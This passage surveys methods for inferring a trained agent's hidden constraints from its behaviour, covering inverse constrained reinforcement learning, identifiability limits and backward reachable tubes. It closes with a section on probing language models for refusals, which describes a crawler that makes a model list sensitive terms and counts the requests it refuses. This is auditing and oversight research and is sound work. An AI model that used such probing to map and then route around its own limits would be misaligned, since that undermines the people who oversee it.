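Scobee and Sastry assume that the agent is good but not perfect at earning reward. In their model, which they take from earlier work on inferring rewards, the probability of a trace ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ respects the constraint C, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all traces that respect C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Traces with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trace e ≈ 2.7 times as probable.

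If the auditor records N independent traces and none of them breaks C, their joint probability is

P(traces | C) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N.

The numerator doesn't depend on C, because the observed traces and their rewards are fixed. The only way to make the observed traces more probable is to make Z(C) smaller, which means banning other traces with a large e^R. The unconstrained model gives each trace a probability proportional to e^R, so the best constraint removes as much of that model's probability as possible without removing any trace the auditor observed.

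Without further limits, the best constraint is always a ban on everything the agent did not do. This overfits in the same way as the prefix tree that permits only the recorded runs. Scobee and Sastry discuss choosing from a library of plausible constraints and penalizing large ones, but their algorithm adds small constraints one at a time and stops early.

### An example with three routes

Suppose the hospital robot can make a delivery by three routes, and its reward is −1 per minute. Route A goes through room X and takes three minutes (R = −3). Route B avoids rooms X and Y and takes five (R = −5). Route C goes through room Y and also takes five (R = −5). The auditor only ever sees the robot take route B.

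Since e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498 and e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067, the unconstrained sum Z is 0.0498 + 0.0067 + 0.0067 ≈ 0.0633, and the probability of B is 0.0067 / 0.0633 ≈ 0.107. Each ban removes a term from the sum.

| Constraint | Routes left | P(B) in one run | P(B) in all of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A, B, C | 0.107 | 0.0000000002 |
| Ban on Y | A, B | 0.119 | 0.0000000006 |
| Ban on X | B, C | 0.5 | 0.001 |
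| Ban on X and Y | B | 1 | 1 |

Banning both rooms is the maximum-likelihood answer after one run and after ten, but the evidence is much stronger after ten. With X already banned, B and C are equally good, so a robot that is free to use Y will choose B half the time. Seeing it choose B once therefore only doubles the odds of a ban on Y, while ten such runs multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the auditor initially thought there was a 1 in 20 chance of a ban on Y, one run raises it to about 10 percent and ten runs raise it to about 98 percent.

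Each run supports a ban on X more strongly than a ban on Y, because the robot gave up two minutes to avoid X. One run multiplies the odds of a ban on X by 0.5 / 0.107 ≈ 4.7. Another version of the model replaces e^R with e^(βR), where a larger β describes a better optimizer. With β = 3, one run multiplies those odds by about 200. The factor for a ban on Y is 2 at any β, since even a better optimizer has no reason to prefer C to B.

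The ten runs must also be independent, like the trials in the first section. If a deterministic robot repeats the same delivery ten times, the factor is 2 instead of 1,024.

If route C took seven minutes instead of five, the robot would have a reason to avoid it even without a ban. Each run would then multiply the odds of a ban on Y by only 1.14, and ten runs would multiply them by about 3.6. If the reward is right, ICRL handles the "no incentive" explanation by giving an avoided action little weight when the reward already explains the avoidance.

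### The greedy algorithm and its stopping rule

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraint and a list of candidates, each of which bans a single situation, action or feature. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute, for every candidate, the probability that a run under the current model would violate it.
2. Discard the candidates that any recorded trace violates.
3. Select the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
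4. Add it to the constraint if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold, and otherwise stop.

In the example, the algorithm first bans X, which removes 79 percent of the probability, and then Y, which removes half of what is left. Choosing the best single ban each time may not give the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that its bans together remove at least 63 percent as much probability as the best combination of the same number of bans.

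Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed frequencies of traces and the model's probabilities. When every recorded run follows route B, this divergence is −ln P(B). Banning X lowers it from 2.24 to 0.69, and then banning Y lowers it to 0. Both drops exceed the threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, so the algorithm would accept both bans.

It would accept them after a single run, because the frequencies are the same whether the robot took B once or ten times. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it doesn't depend on the number of runs. This is a flaw for an auditor, who needs that number to judge whether the robot's choices are strong evidence or could be chance. The auditor can fix this by multiplying the improvement by the number of runs, which gives the gain in log-likelihood. If the auditor required a gain of 3, or odds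 of about 20 to 1, the algorithm would need five runs before it banned Y.

In tests on a 9-by-9 grid with known constraints, they found more false bans as they lowered the threshold and fewer as they added traces. With fewer than ten traces and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely, but many of its bans were false. With 100 traces and the threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found a banned feature, a banned action and banned squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever do that anyway.

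They also tried the algorithm on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the walkers' reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room. It did not mark every blocked square, because the ones it marked already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free squares as blocked.

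Measuring the baseline is the strongest part of this experiment. An auditor could do something similar by using a copy of the policy from before its safety training as the baseline, and treating a change in behavior as the effect of a new constraint. But this only works if the later training did not also change the policy's abilities or goal.

### Constraints as neural networks

A robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds has too many possible situations to list as candidate constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network ζ(s, a) that scores each action a in state s from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). A trace's score is the product of its steps' scores, so one forbidden step rules out the whole trace.

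Training alternates between two tasks. The first is to train an imitator, a new policy that earns as much of the nominal reward as it can under the current constraint. The second is to adjust the constraint network by following

(average of ∇ log ζ over the recorded traces) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the imitator's traces),

where ∇ is the direction in which the network's parameters must change to raise the score. The adjustment permits more of what the recorded agent does and less of what the imitator does. Where they do the same thing, the two terms cancel. An extra penalty on low scores discourages bans that explain nothing.

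In the three-route example, the imitator begins without a constraint and takes route A in 79 percent of its runs. The recorded robot never takes A, so the score of room X falls. The next imitator splits its runs between B and C, so the score of Y falls. The third takes only B, as the robot does, so training stops.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that could move most easily backwards but were forbidden to go back past a certain line. Their imitators did as well as the agents that had produced the traces. A rival method adapted from imitation learning, which adds a learned penalty to the reward, also did as well.

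The researchers then transferred each method's constraint, learned from a four-legged robot, to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the ICRL constraint let the new robots reach expert performance. Under the other method's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, which suggests that the method had banned far too much. An imitator's correct behavior is therefore weak evidence that its constraint is correct, because an overly broad ban can go unnoticed until a new task requires something it forbids.

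The formula for P(ξ) is exact only if actions have predictable results. On a slippery floor, a robot may stay out of a room by chance, and the formula doesn't distinguish chance from choice. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to random outcomes and proves that the adapted version converges when there are few enough situations to list.

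### Soft constraints

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rules out a ban on room X after a single recorded entry, even if the policy gave up reward to avoid the room in the other 999 runs. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) allows for such cases by inferring soft constraints.

Their procedure finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current cost function and adds it to a growing collection. It then looks for a new cost function that maximizes the lowest cost among the collected policies while keeping the recorded agent's average cost within the threshold. Policies that earn more reward than the recorded agent thus exceed the threshold one after another. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with a policy that produces the same traces as the recorded agent, if only one policy earns that agent's reward.

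The theorem guarantees the behavior but not the constraint, since different cost functions can lead to the same behavior. The version used in the experiments has a simpler second step and no guarantee, but it still recovered the planted constraints fairly well. In four small worlds, the mean squared error between the learned and true cost was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the neural method of Anwar and colleagues.

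Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the recorded agent is not very good at its task, their method will find constraints under which its behavior becomes optimal. This would seriously mislead an audit, because a robot that takes long routes due to bad planning would appear to obey bans on short ones.

### Distributions over constraints

The methods so far return a single constraint, even when the evidence is weak. A Bayesian method returns a probability for each possible constraint, such as the 10 percent and 98 percent for the ban on Y. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) approximates these probabilities by random sampling, because there can be too many possible constraints for an exact calculation. At each step the algorithm picks a feature and proposes switching its ban on or off, or changing the size of its penalty.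 It accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new constraint explains people's preferences between demonstrations. The share of steps in which a ban is on estimates its probability.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 percent. A network outputs a probability distribution over how permissible a trace is, and the method uses the value that the true permissibility should exceed with 90 percent probability. The resulting constraint is meant to be at least as strict as the real one, with the chosen confidence. When there are few traces, the distribution is wide, so the constraint becomes very strict and the imitator earns little reward. The user can take this as a signal to collect more traces.

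The trade-off appeared in their tests on a simulated walking robot. With 150 traces, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 percent reduced both the imitator's violations and its reward. At 80 percent confidence, going from 100 to 300 traces increased the reward while violations stayed below 20 percent. Subramanian and colleagues read such violation rates as confirmation of the confidence level, but a violation rate measures how often the imitator breaks a rule, whereas the confidence level is the probability that the learned rule is strict enough.

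Erring on the strict side makes sense when building a safe robot, but it is dangerous in an audit, because an inferred constraint that is stricter than the real one overstates the policy's restraint. An auditor should instead use the lenient end of the distribution and report only the bans that the policy very probably obeys.

### How well the methods do on benchmarks

Nobody knows the true constraints of human drivers or of most trained policies, so researchers test ICRL with constraints they choose themselves. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built five tasks with simulated robots and two highway driving tasks based on recordings of real traffic. For each task, they trained an agent to obey a known constraint, recorded its behavior and discarded any run that violated the constraint. They also checked that agents trained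 without the constraint broke it to earn more reward, which meets the incentive condition from the first section.

Each method then had to infer the constraint and train an imitator under it. The table shows how often the imitators broke the planted constraint in 100 test runs. The Bayesian method, Liu, Luo and colleagues' own, learns a distribution over how permissible each action is.

| Task | Planted constraint | Neural method of Anwar and colleagues | Bayesian method |
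| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | position ≥ −3 | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | position ≥ −3 | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | position ≥ −0.015 | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | position ≥ −3 | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | position ≤ 0.5 | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed | at most 40 m/s | 31% | 24% |
| Highway distance | at least 20 m | 41% | 31% |

These are poor results for such simple constraints and favorable conditions. The methods were given the reward the agents had trained on, and almost every task had one constraint that could be written as a single inequality. An auditor of a real policy would have none of these advantages.

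A low violation rate can also be misleading, because a car that makes little progress will rarely break a speed limit. The method that adds a learned penalty to the reward had the lowest rates on the highway, 14 and 19 percent, but its cars drove badly. On the speed task, where the limit was 40 m/s, they scored −19.3, against −0.9 for the Bayesian method.

Liu, Luo and colleagues then made the tasks harder. When the recorded agents broke the constraint in 20, 50 and 80 percent of runs, the imitators' violations rose. The neural method of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, but even its performance dropped sharply at 80 percent. Small random disturbances in the robots' movements did little harm, and sometimes helped by making the learned constraint stricter. When the highway task had both speed and distance constraints, violations stayed about the same but the imitators earned much less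 reward.

This benchmark mainly measures the imitator's behavior. The transfer experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows why that is not enough for an auditor, who needs to know how closely the learned constraint matches the planted one.

### Learning without unsafe data

The neural methods improve by letting an imitator try actions that may turn out to be forbidden, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. Earlier methods that learn only from recordings avoid this, but they need some recordings that may include violations. Zhang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that recordings of behavior that obeys the constraints can be enough.

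Their method first learns from the recordings how actions change the situation. It then takes short stretches of recorded behavior, alters the actions slightly at random and simulates the results, so no robot has to carry out forbidden behavior. If an altered stretch would have received more reward than the original, counting an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as probably forbidden. This procedure applies the proof from the start of this section.

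The recorded steps also provide evidence. If an agent stops at a line even though going further would increase its reward, the line is probably a boundary. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best solution under constraints, express this mathematically. When the form of the constraint is known and only a number is missing, these conditions can be enough to find it. From one trace of the Half-Cheetah robot, Zhang and colleagues estimated a limit of −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For the Ant robot they estimated −2.05 instead of −3, and they link this larger error to recordings that were further from optimal.

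Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden area with the true one in four simulated mazes. They divided the area the two share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings with possible violations. This tests the constraint directly, but only in part. For every method, they counted the 15 percent of the maze with the highest cost as forbidden, so the score measures how well a method located the forbidden area, not how well it estimated the area's size.

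On five robot tasks, imitators trained under the new constraints had 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. On one task with a four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand steps.

For an auditor with only a log, this method is an advance on specification mining because the simulated detours supply the negative examples that logs lack. But those examples are only as good as the assumed reward and the learned simulation. The method also raises the average cost of an entire detour, although the proof implies only that at least one of its steps is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues report that many steps in the selected detours were forbidden, but permitted steps on the way to a forbidden room can still be assigned a higher cost.

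### Agents with different goals

Assuming a single reward is unrealistic when the traces come from several agents, or from one agent that works for people with different wishes. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer shared constraints and separate preferences together. In their test, ten traces came from an agent that liked walking on grass and ten from one that liked rocks, and water was forbidden to both. The traces weren't labelled by agent.

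It repeatedly estimates how likely each trace is to belong to each type of agent, fits a reward to each type, and adds bans that make the whole set of traces more probable. It considers banning only places that no agent visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural method. If every square is marked either forbidden or permitted, that is less than one wrong square out of 25, compared with about six for the maximum-likelihood method.

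Separating the two types of agent explains little of this gain. When Shah and colleagues made their method treat all the traces as coming from one type, the error was still only 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. The improvement over the older methods probably comes from learning the reward instead of assuming it. That would help auditors, who rarely know the reward, but the test used a small grid with four types of terrain, which is much simpler than a deployed system. The method also needs to know the number of agent types in advance, and it handles only hard constraints.

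It still produced false bans on squares that neither agent had any reason to visit. Traces of different journeys could fix this, though more traces of the same journeys might not. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes choosing each new start and goal so that the demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraint as much as possible. In the three-route example, with X already banned, an auditor could move the pickup point so that the route through Y takes three minutes and the route around it still takes five. A robot that is free to use Y would go around it 12 percent of the time, so one detour would multiply the odds of a ban on Y by 8.4, slightly more than three runs from the old pickup point would together.

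## When behavior determines the constraint and when it does not

Moving the pickup point makes each run more informative, but some questions about a constraint stay open however many runs the auditor records. A constraint is identifiable from a kind of behavior if enough of that behavior would rule out every other constraint. If two constraints would lead to the same behavior in every run the auditor could observe, neither is identifiable. Gold's theorem gave one example, for logs without rewards. Knowing the reward helps, but Liu and colleagues still describe ICRL as an ill-posed problem, because several constraints can explain the same traces. The usual remedy is to report the smallest one, which makes the answer unique, but the real constraint may be larger.

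### A ban or a strong dislike

In the three-route example, route A passes through room X and takes three minutes, while B and C take five. Suppose X is not banned, but entering it reduces the robot's reward by 4 points. Route A then has a reward of −7 and the other two have −5, so the robot chooses A with probability e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + 2e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.063. There is a 52 percent chance that it never takes A in ten runs. The auditor needs about 46 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the robot in X at least once.

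Each extra point of dislike multiplies that number by about 2.7. Raising the stakes is much more efficient than watching for longer. The last column shows the results if the auditor closes a corridor, so that B and C take twelve minutes.

| Penalty for entering X | Runs needed when B and C take 5 minutes | Runs needed when B and C take 12 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 6 | 329 | 2 |
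| 8 | 2,419 | 4 |
| 10 | 17,862 | 18 |

These numbers depend on the robot varying its route as the e^R model predicts. A robot that always takes its best route would never enter X while B and C take five minutes, however long the auditor watched. With the corridor closed, it would enter on the first run if the penalty were 4, 6 or 8, and never if it were 10. If the auditor still sees no entries, they can conclude only that the robot gives up at least nine minutes to stay out of X.

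As the first section noted, a soft constraint behaves much like a penalty as long as conditions stay the same. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that the two can produce exactly the same policy if the agent randomizes smoothly, as in the e^R model. In its simplest example, an agent has two actions, such as taking a lift or a ramp. The lift is worth 2 points more, but the agent may take it at most three times in four. This cap lowers its use of the lift from 88 percent of the time to 75 percent. An uncapped agent that values the lift at only 1.1 points more also takes it 75 percent of the time, and so does a capped agent that values it at 5 points more. Their behavior differs only when someone removes the cap. The agent with the 5-point preference then takes the lift 99 percent of the time, while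 the agent that never had a cap stays at 75 percent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of ICRL, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. They show that the example is typical. Whenever a constraint is active, meaning that the policy uses its whole budget, the behavior fits a wider range of rewards than it would otherwise. They also tested inferring a reward while ignoring the constraints, on a 36-square grid with two restricted areas. The inferred reward almost reproduced the agent's behavior, with an error of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the error rose to 0.28 when they lifted the restrictions. A method that accounted for the constraints had an error of only 0.02 after the same change. An explanation that fits the recorded behavior almost perfectly can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent would do without its constraint.

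Ignoring the constraint can also be dangerous when nothing has changed. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that may use each of two actions at most half the time, so it has to choose between them at random with equal probability. An analyst who explains this by reward alone must conclude that the actions are equally valuable, because otherwise the agent would always take the better one. But if they are equally valuable, always taking the first action is also optimal, and that breaks the constraint. This does not contradict the result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose agents randomize by nature and so have only one best policy.

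Comparing the same agent's behavior across tasks can distinguish a constraint from a fixed penalty. Suppose both actions are worth 1 in one task, while in another the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The constrained agent chooses each action half the time in both tasks. No fixed penalty can explain this, because a penalty that made the actions equally attractive in one task would leave a gap of 1 between them in the other. Lindner and colleagues use this example to prove that a single shared penalty may not explain an agent's behavior across several tasks.

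Driving experiments show the practical harm of confusing an inferred reward with a constraint. At a simulated crossroads, cars trained on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but disregarded speed limits and safe distances that conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

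ICRL removes the ambiguity by fixing the reward in advance. If the known reward contains no dislike of room X, only a ban can explain why the robot gives up two minutes to avoid it. The result is therefore not evidence against a dislike, because the auditor assumed from the start that there was none. Gaurav and colleagues conclude that a method for learning the reward and the constraints together would need a rule for choosing between combinations of them.

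Lindner and colleagues show how much an analyst can learn about a constraint without knowing the rewards. If two policies each keep within a budget on average, so does any random mixture of them. All mixtures of the recorded policies are therefore safe, and Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be. In their tests, every solution the method found within this set was safe. An audit needs to establish what the constraint forbids, however, and this method can only show what it permits. An agent that valued all behaviors equally would have no reason to prefer any other behavior, so the absence of a behavior from the record doesn't prove that it is forbidden.

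### Limits that never bind

A speed limit of 100 km/h leaves no mark on the records of a driver who never wants to go faster than 80. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by sorting every action in every situation into one of three groups:

- The agent takes the action, so the constraint must permit it.
- The agent never takes the action although it would earn more, so the action must break the constraint.
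- The agent never takes the action and would gain nothing from it, so a ban would make no difference to its behavior.

Yue and colleagues leave actions of the last kind out of the constraint because they want the smallest explanation. In two of their four test grids, some of the forbidden squares had no effect on the agent's best route, so the learned constraint never fully matched the real one.

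Even a ban that affects the route may be detectable only at the edge of the banned area. Suppose a ward is off limits to a robot that moves at most half a meter per step. The robot can't reach the middle of the ward without first stepping into the outermost half meter, so a ban on that strip alone would explain why it never took a shortcut through the middle. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, prove that safe runs can establish a ban only on states within one step of the boundary.

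They illustrate the remaining ambiguity with a 5-by-5 grid, on which the forbidden region could be any of 2²⁵ sets of squares, or about 34 million. After four demonstrations, 256 of these sets still avoid every square the agent visited. Only three of those also block every route that would have scored better than the agent's. At least one of two particular squares must be forbidden, but no task has a better-scoring route that passes through only one of them, so further demonstrations can't show which. Chou and colleagues suggest reporting only the squares that are forbidden in every remaining set. To find them, the analyst assumes that a square is permitted and checks whether any consistent set is left. This is a sensible standard for an audit because it attributes to the policy only constraints that the demonstrations prove.

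*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to show how much behavior it would take to determine a constraint completely. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, that gives 400 numbers, so each policy is a point in a 400-dimensional space. A policy's expected cost is the sum of these numbers weighted by the unknown costs. The policies that exactly use up the budget therefore lie on a flat surface, with permitted policies on one side and forbidden ones on the other. Just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane, 400 such policies determine this surface, and its orientation gives the costs, up to a common scale.

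An auditor would thus need 400 distinct policies, each the best the constraint allows for its own task. Each policy would have to earn less reward than would be possible without the constraint, and none could be a mixture of the others. Hardly any audit could meet these conditions.

The count is also optimistic, because the 400 numbers can't vary independently. Apart from where its runs begin and end, a robot leaves each square as often as it enters. Suppose someone charges the robot a toll for entering a square and refunds it when the robot leaves. If the refund is adjusted for discounting, the total cost of every policy changes by the same amount, so the same policies still have the lowest cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this freedom "potential shaping" when they discuss rewards, and the same algebra applies to costs. Each of the 100 squares can have its own toll, so 100 of the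 400 dimensions stay undetermined, whatever policies the auditor records on that grid.

Kim and colleagues regard full identifiability as too strong a goal, because it requires knowing the cost of actions that no realistic task would make attractive. They assume instead that tasks come at random from a fixed mix. If the analyst has seen enough tasks, a new agent trained under the learned constraint will, on average over that mix, earn nearly as much reward as the original agents and be nearly as safe. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks, but the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of forbidden squares, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 69.

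This guarantee covers the new agent's behavior, so the inferred constraint may still be wrong in situations the tasks rarely lead to. It also applies only on average across tasks, so it no longer holds if someone selects tasks for which the inferred constraint is wrong.

Their maze experiment shows the benefit of varied tasks. A simulated four-legged robot could walk through the maze walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the agents that produced the recordings had learned to go around. From the recordings for a single task, the method inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together approximately reproduced the real walls.

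Another way to reduce the data needed is to assume that the constraint has a simple form. When Kim and colleagues considered only constraints that were linear functions of the robot's speed or position, they recovered a speed limit and a boundary line from a single task. After they added noise to the recorded agent's actions, they no longer recovered the exact constraint.

### Failure and the point of no return

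Suppose a self-driving car obeys a rule against hitting walls. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. It will therefore never be driving toward a wall at that speed when the wall is less than 40 meters away, and ICRL may infer that distance as the constraint. With brakes that slow the car by 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 meters, so the inferred constraint changes even though the rule is the same.

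Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that this is a general property of the method. They distinguish the failure set, the states in which the car has already hit the wall, from the backward reachable tube, all the states from which a crash is inevitable. Scobee and Sastry's dead ends, such as the one-way ramp into Room 12, are the same idea on a grid.

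The proof starts from the fact that a car inside the tube can't avoid crashing. A car that never crashes therefore never enters the tube. A ban on crashing and a ban on entering the tube permit exactly the same policies, so no recording of safe driving can distinguish them.

Qadri and colleagues then show which of the two bans the method reports. It compares the recorded agent with an imitator that has no constraint yet, and trains a classifier to tell them apart by the states they visit. The best classifier gives each state s the score

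log(ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s)),

where ρ₀ is how often the imitator visits the state and ρ_E is how often the recorded agent does. Both randomize enough to try everything open to them, so the imitator sometimes visits every state, while the recorded agent sometimes visits every state outside the tube and never visits one inside it. The score is therefore infinite exactly inside the tube, and the method marks the whole tube as forbidden.

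The first part of the proof applies to any method that learns from safe behavior. The second part requires perfect training and recordings that cover every safe state, though recordings of many tasks can together provide that coverage. A method biased toward small constraints might return only the wall, but the recordings would not support that answer any better than the alternatives.

In Qadri and colleagues' experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car was agile, and the other had less than half as much control over its speed and turning. The researchers recorded about 200 trips with each version and calculated its true tube with a separate numerical solver. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint resembled the corresponding tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to areas that the trips didn't cover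 well. The agile car's tube was almost identical to the obstacle, which they think explains why earlier studies, which often used agile systems, seemed to show that ICRL recovers the true constraint. An experiment with two cars and one obstacle is limited evidence by itself, but it supports a proof.

The tube is often more useful than the failure set for building a controller, because a controller that stays out of the tube can always avoid failing. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this to train a function that keeps a robot in states from which it can remain safe.

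The tube becomes a problem when the constraint is applied to a different system. A limit learned from the car with weak brakes makes a car with strong brakes start braking 40 meters from the wall, when 25 would be enough. Qadri and colleagues also expect excessive caution when a constraint learned from a moderately agile system is applied to a less agile one. This seems to be a mistake, because the weakly braked car's tube contains the strongly braked car's tube, so any policy that keeps the weakly braked car from crashing also keeps it out of both tubes. Under the 25-meter limit, that car would still start braking at 40 meters.

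That reassurance applies to a planner that accounts for the car's actual braking ability, but not to a monitor that triggers at a preset distance. Suppose an auditor installs a monitor that makes the car brake when it comes within 40 meters of a wall at 20 m/s. If wear has reduced the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 meters to stop and will hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

Inferred rewards have a similar limitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward inferred in one environment predicts the best behavior in all slightly different environments, and under any budget, only if it is correct up to a constant. If the reward could take any form, behavior in a single environment can't guarantee this, because added rewards and penalties that cancel out in one environment may not cancel out in another. They show that restricting the reward to a suitable form can be enough. When they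 assumed that only squares on the edge of their grid could carry a reward, the inferred reward predicted the agent's behavior almost perfectly, even after they lifted the restrictions on the agent.

An auditor who knows how the car brakes can partly undo the effect of the tube. At 2 m/s, the weakly braked car stops in 0.4 meters, so its slow approaches show almost exactly where the wall is. Qadri and colleagues also suggest describing constraints in terms that don't depend on how the system moves. For example, *ILCL* (2025) learned in simulation a rule about keeping stable contact, which a real robot then applied while inserting a peg into shallow holes with slopes of −25, 60 and 90 degrees. Lindner and colleagues, who express constraints as budgets on chosen features, learned theirs on a grid where 20 percent of moves were random. The constraints remained safe on a grid without random moves,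 but policies copied directly from the recordings did not.

### What an auditor can settle by choosing the tests

Choosing a test to suit the question, as in closing a corridor to make B and C longer, can also show which part of a shortcut is forbidden. If the agent refuses a better route that passes through five squares of unknown status, we learn only that at least one of them is forbidden, which rules out one of the 32 possible combinations. We learn more when the better route differs from a permitted one in a single square, because a refusal then shows that this square is forbidden and rules out half of the combinations. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a recorded run fixed and vary a short piece of it. An auditor can do the same with real tests by blocking doors until the short route differs from the long one in only one doubtful square.

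Yue and colleagues automate the choice of which situations to observe. Their setting suits an auditor with a simulator, because the learner moves around the environment and can see what the recorded agent would do in each situation it reaches. They prove that the error in the inferred costs depends on how actions change the situation and what the agent does, both of which the learner has to estimate. One of their algorithms, BEAR, explores where uncertainty about the costs is greatest. The number of observations it needs grows in proportion to the number of situation-action pairs and with the inverse square of the permitted error.

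BEAR wastes observations on places that no good policy would visit. The other algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might still be optimal, meaning those that earn a high reward and stay within the estimated budget, with some margin for error. In the four test grids, where 5 percent of moves were random, PCSE needed the fewest observations of the six strategies compared. All six ended with similar results, so exploring well saves observations but doesn't make more of the constraint identifiable.

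To reveal a limit that never binds, the auditor has to give the policy a reason to cross it, as in the Room 12 test. Kim and colleagues learn from whatever tasks are in the recordings, but they mention earlier work by Amin, Jiang and Singh in which the learner could choose the tasks. This would suit an auditor better, because a few tasks aimed at a suspected limit can be more informative than hundreds that never come near it.

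Separating a failure from its tube requires changing the system. Qadri and colleagues propose collecting recordings from systems that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With the two cars, this leaves the 25-meter limit. A third car with better brakes would reduce the limit further, but at 20 m/s it would always remain some distance from the wall, because no car can stop instantly.

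Their proposal assumes that each system has a policy suited to its own dynamics. An auditor usually has one trained network, which may not adjust when someone fits better brakes, so changing the brakes is a useful test. If the car now brakes at 25 meters, its policy depends on the brakes and the constraint is probably about the wall. If it still brakes at 40 meters, the network has learned a fixed distance, even if its training only penalized crashes. Braking at that distance would be harmless with the better brakes but dangerous if the brakes were worn.

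With a simulator, the auditor can also test the interior of a forbidden region by starting the robot in the middle of it. A robot that leaves by the nearest exit, even when its delivery lies the other way, probably treats the interior as forbidden too. But if the robot never entered the region during training, its behavior there may be an accident of how the training generalized. The auditor should repeat the test from several starting points before inferring a rule from the result.

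## Behavioral probing of language models: finding what a model will not do

An auditor can put a language model in a new situation just by typing a description of it. This is much easier than blocking doors or starting a robot in the middle of a ward, so membership queries like those Angluin's learner uses take almost no effort. But the other things the earlier methods relied on are missing.

ICRL requires a nominal reward, but no one knows what reward to assign a chatbot for answering a question about a political protest. Specification mining requires a fixed list of events, but a model's input can be any text. The replies are also hard to classify. A robot either enters Room 12 or stays out, whereas a model can refuse, change the subject, answer half the question, or repeat an official line in a long, fluent reply, so someone has to decide which of these count as abstaining.

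Researchers use a simpler baseline instead of a reward. They may assume that a model trained to be helpful would have answered a request if nothing had stopped it, or look at how other companies' models answer the same request. For agents that carry out tasks, researchers can also write a limit into the task and count how often the agent breaks it.

### Searching for refusals

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, set out to list every topic that a model refuses to discuss, a task they call refusal discovery. Their program works like a web crawler, except that it follows related topics instead of links. It starts from one generic term and repeats three steps:

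1. It gets the model to list sensitive terms related to one it already has, and keeps the first ten.
2. It removes duplicates by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Rager and colleagues chose the cutoff with the help of 154 pairs of terms that they had labeled by hand.
3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new term, then sends those requests to the model in the ordinary way. If the model refuses at least half the time, the term counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further searching.

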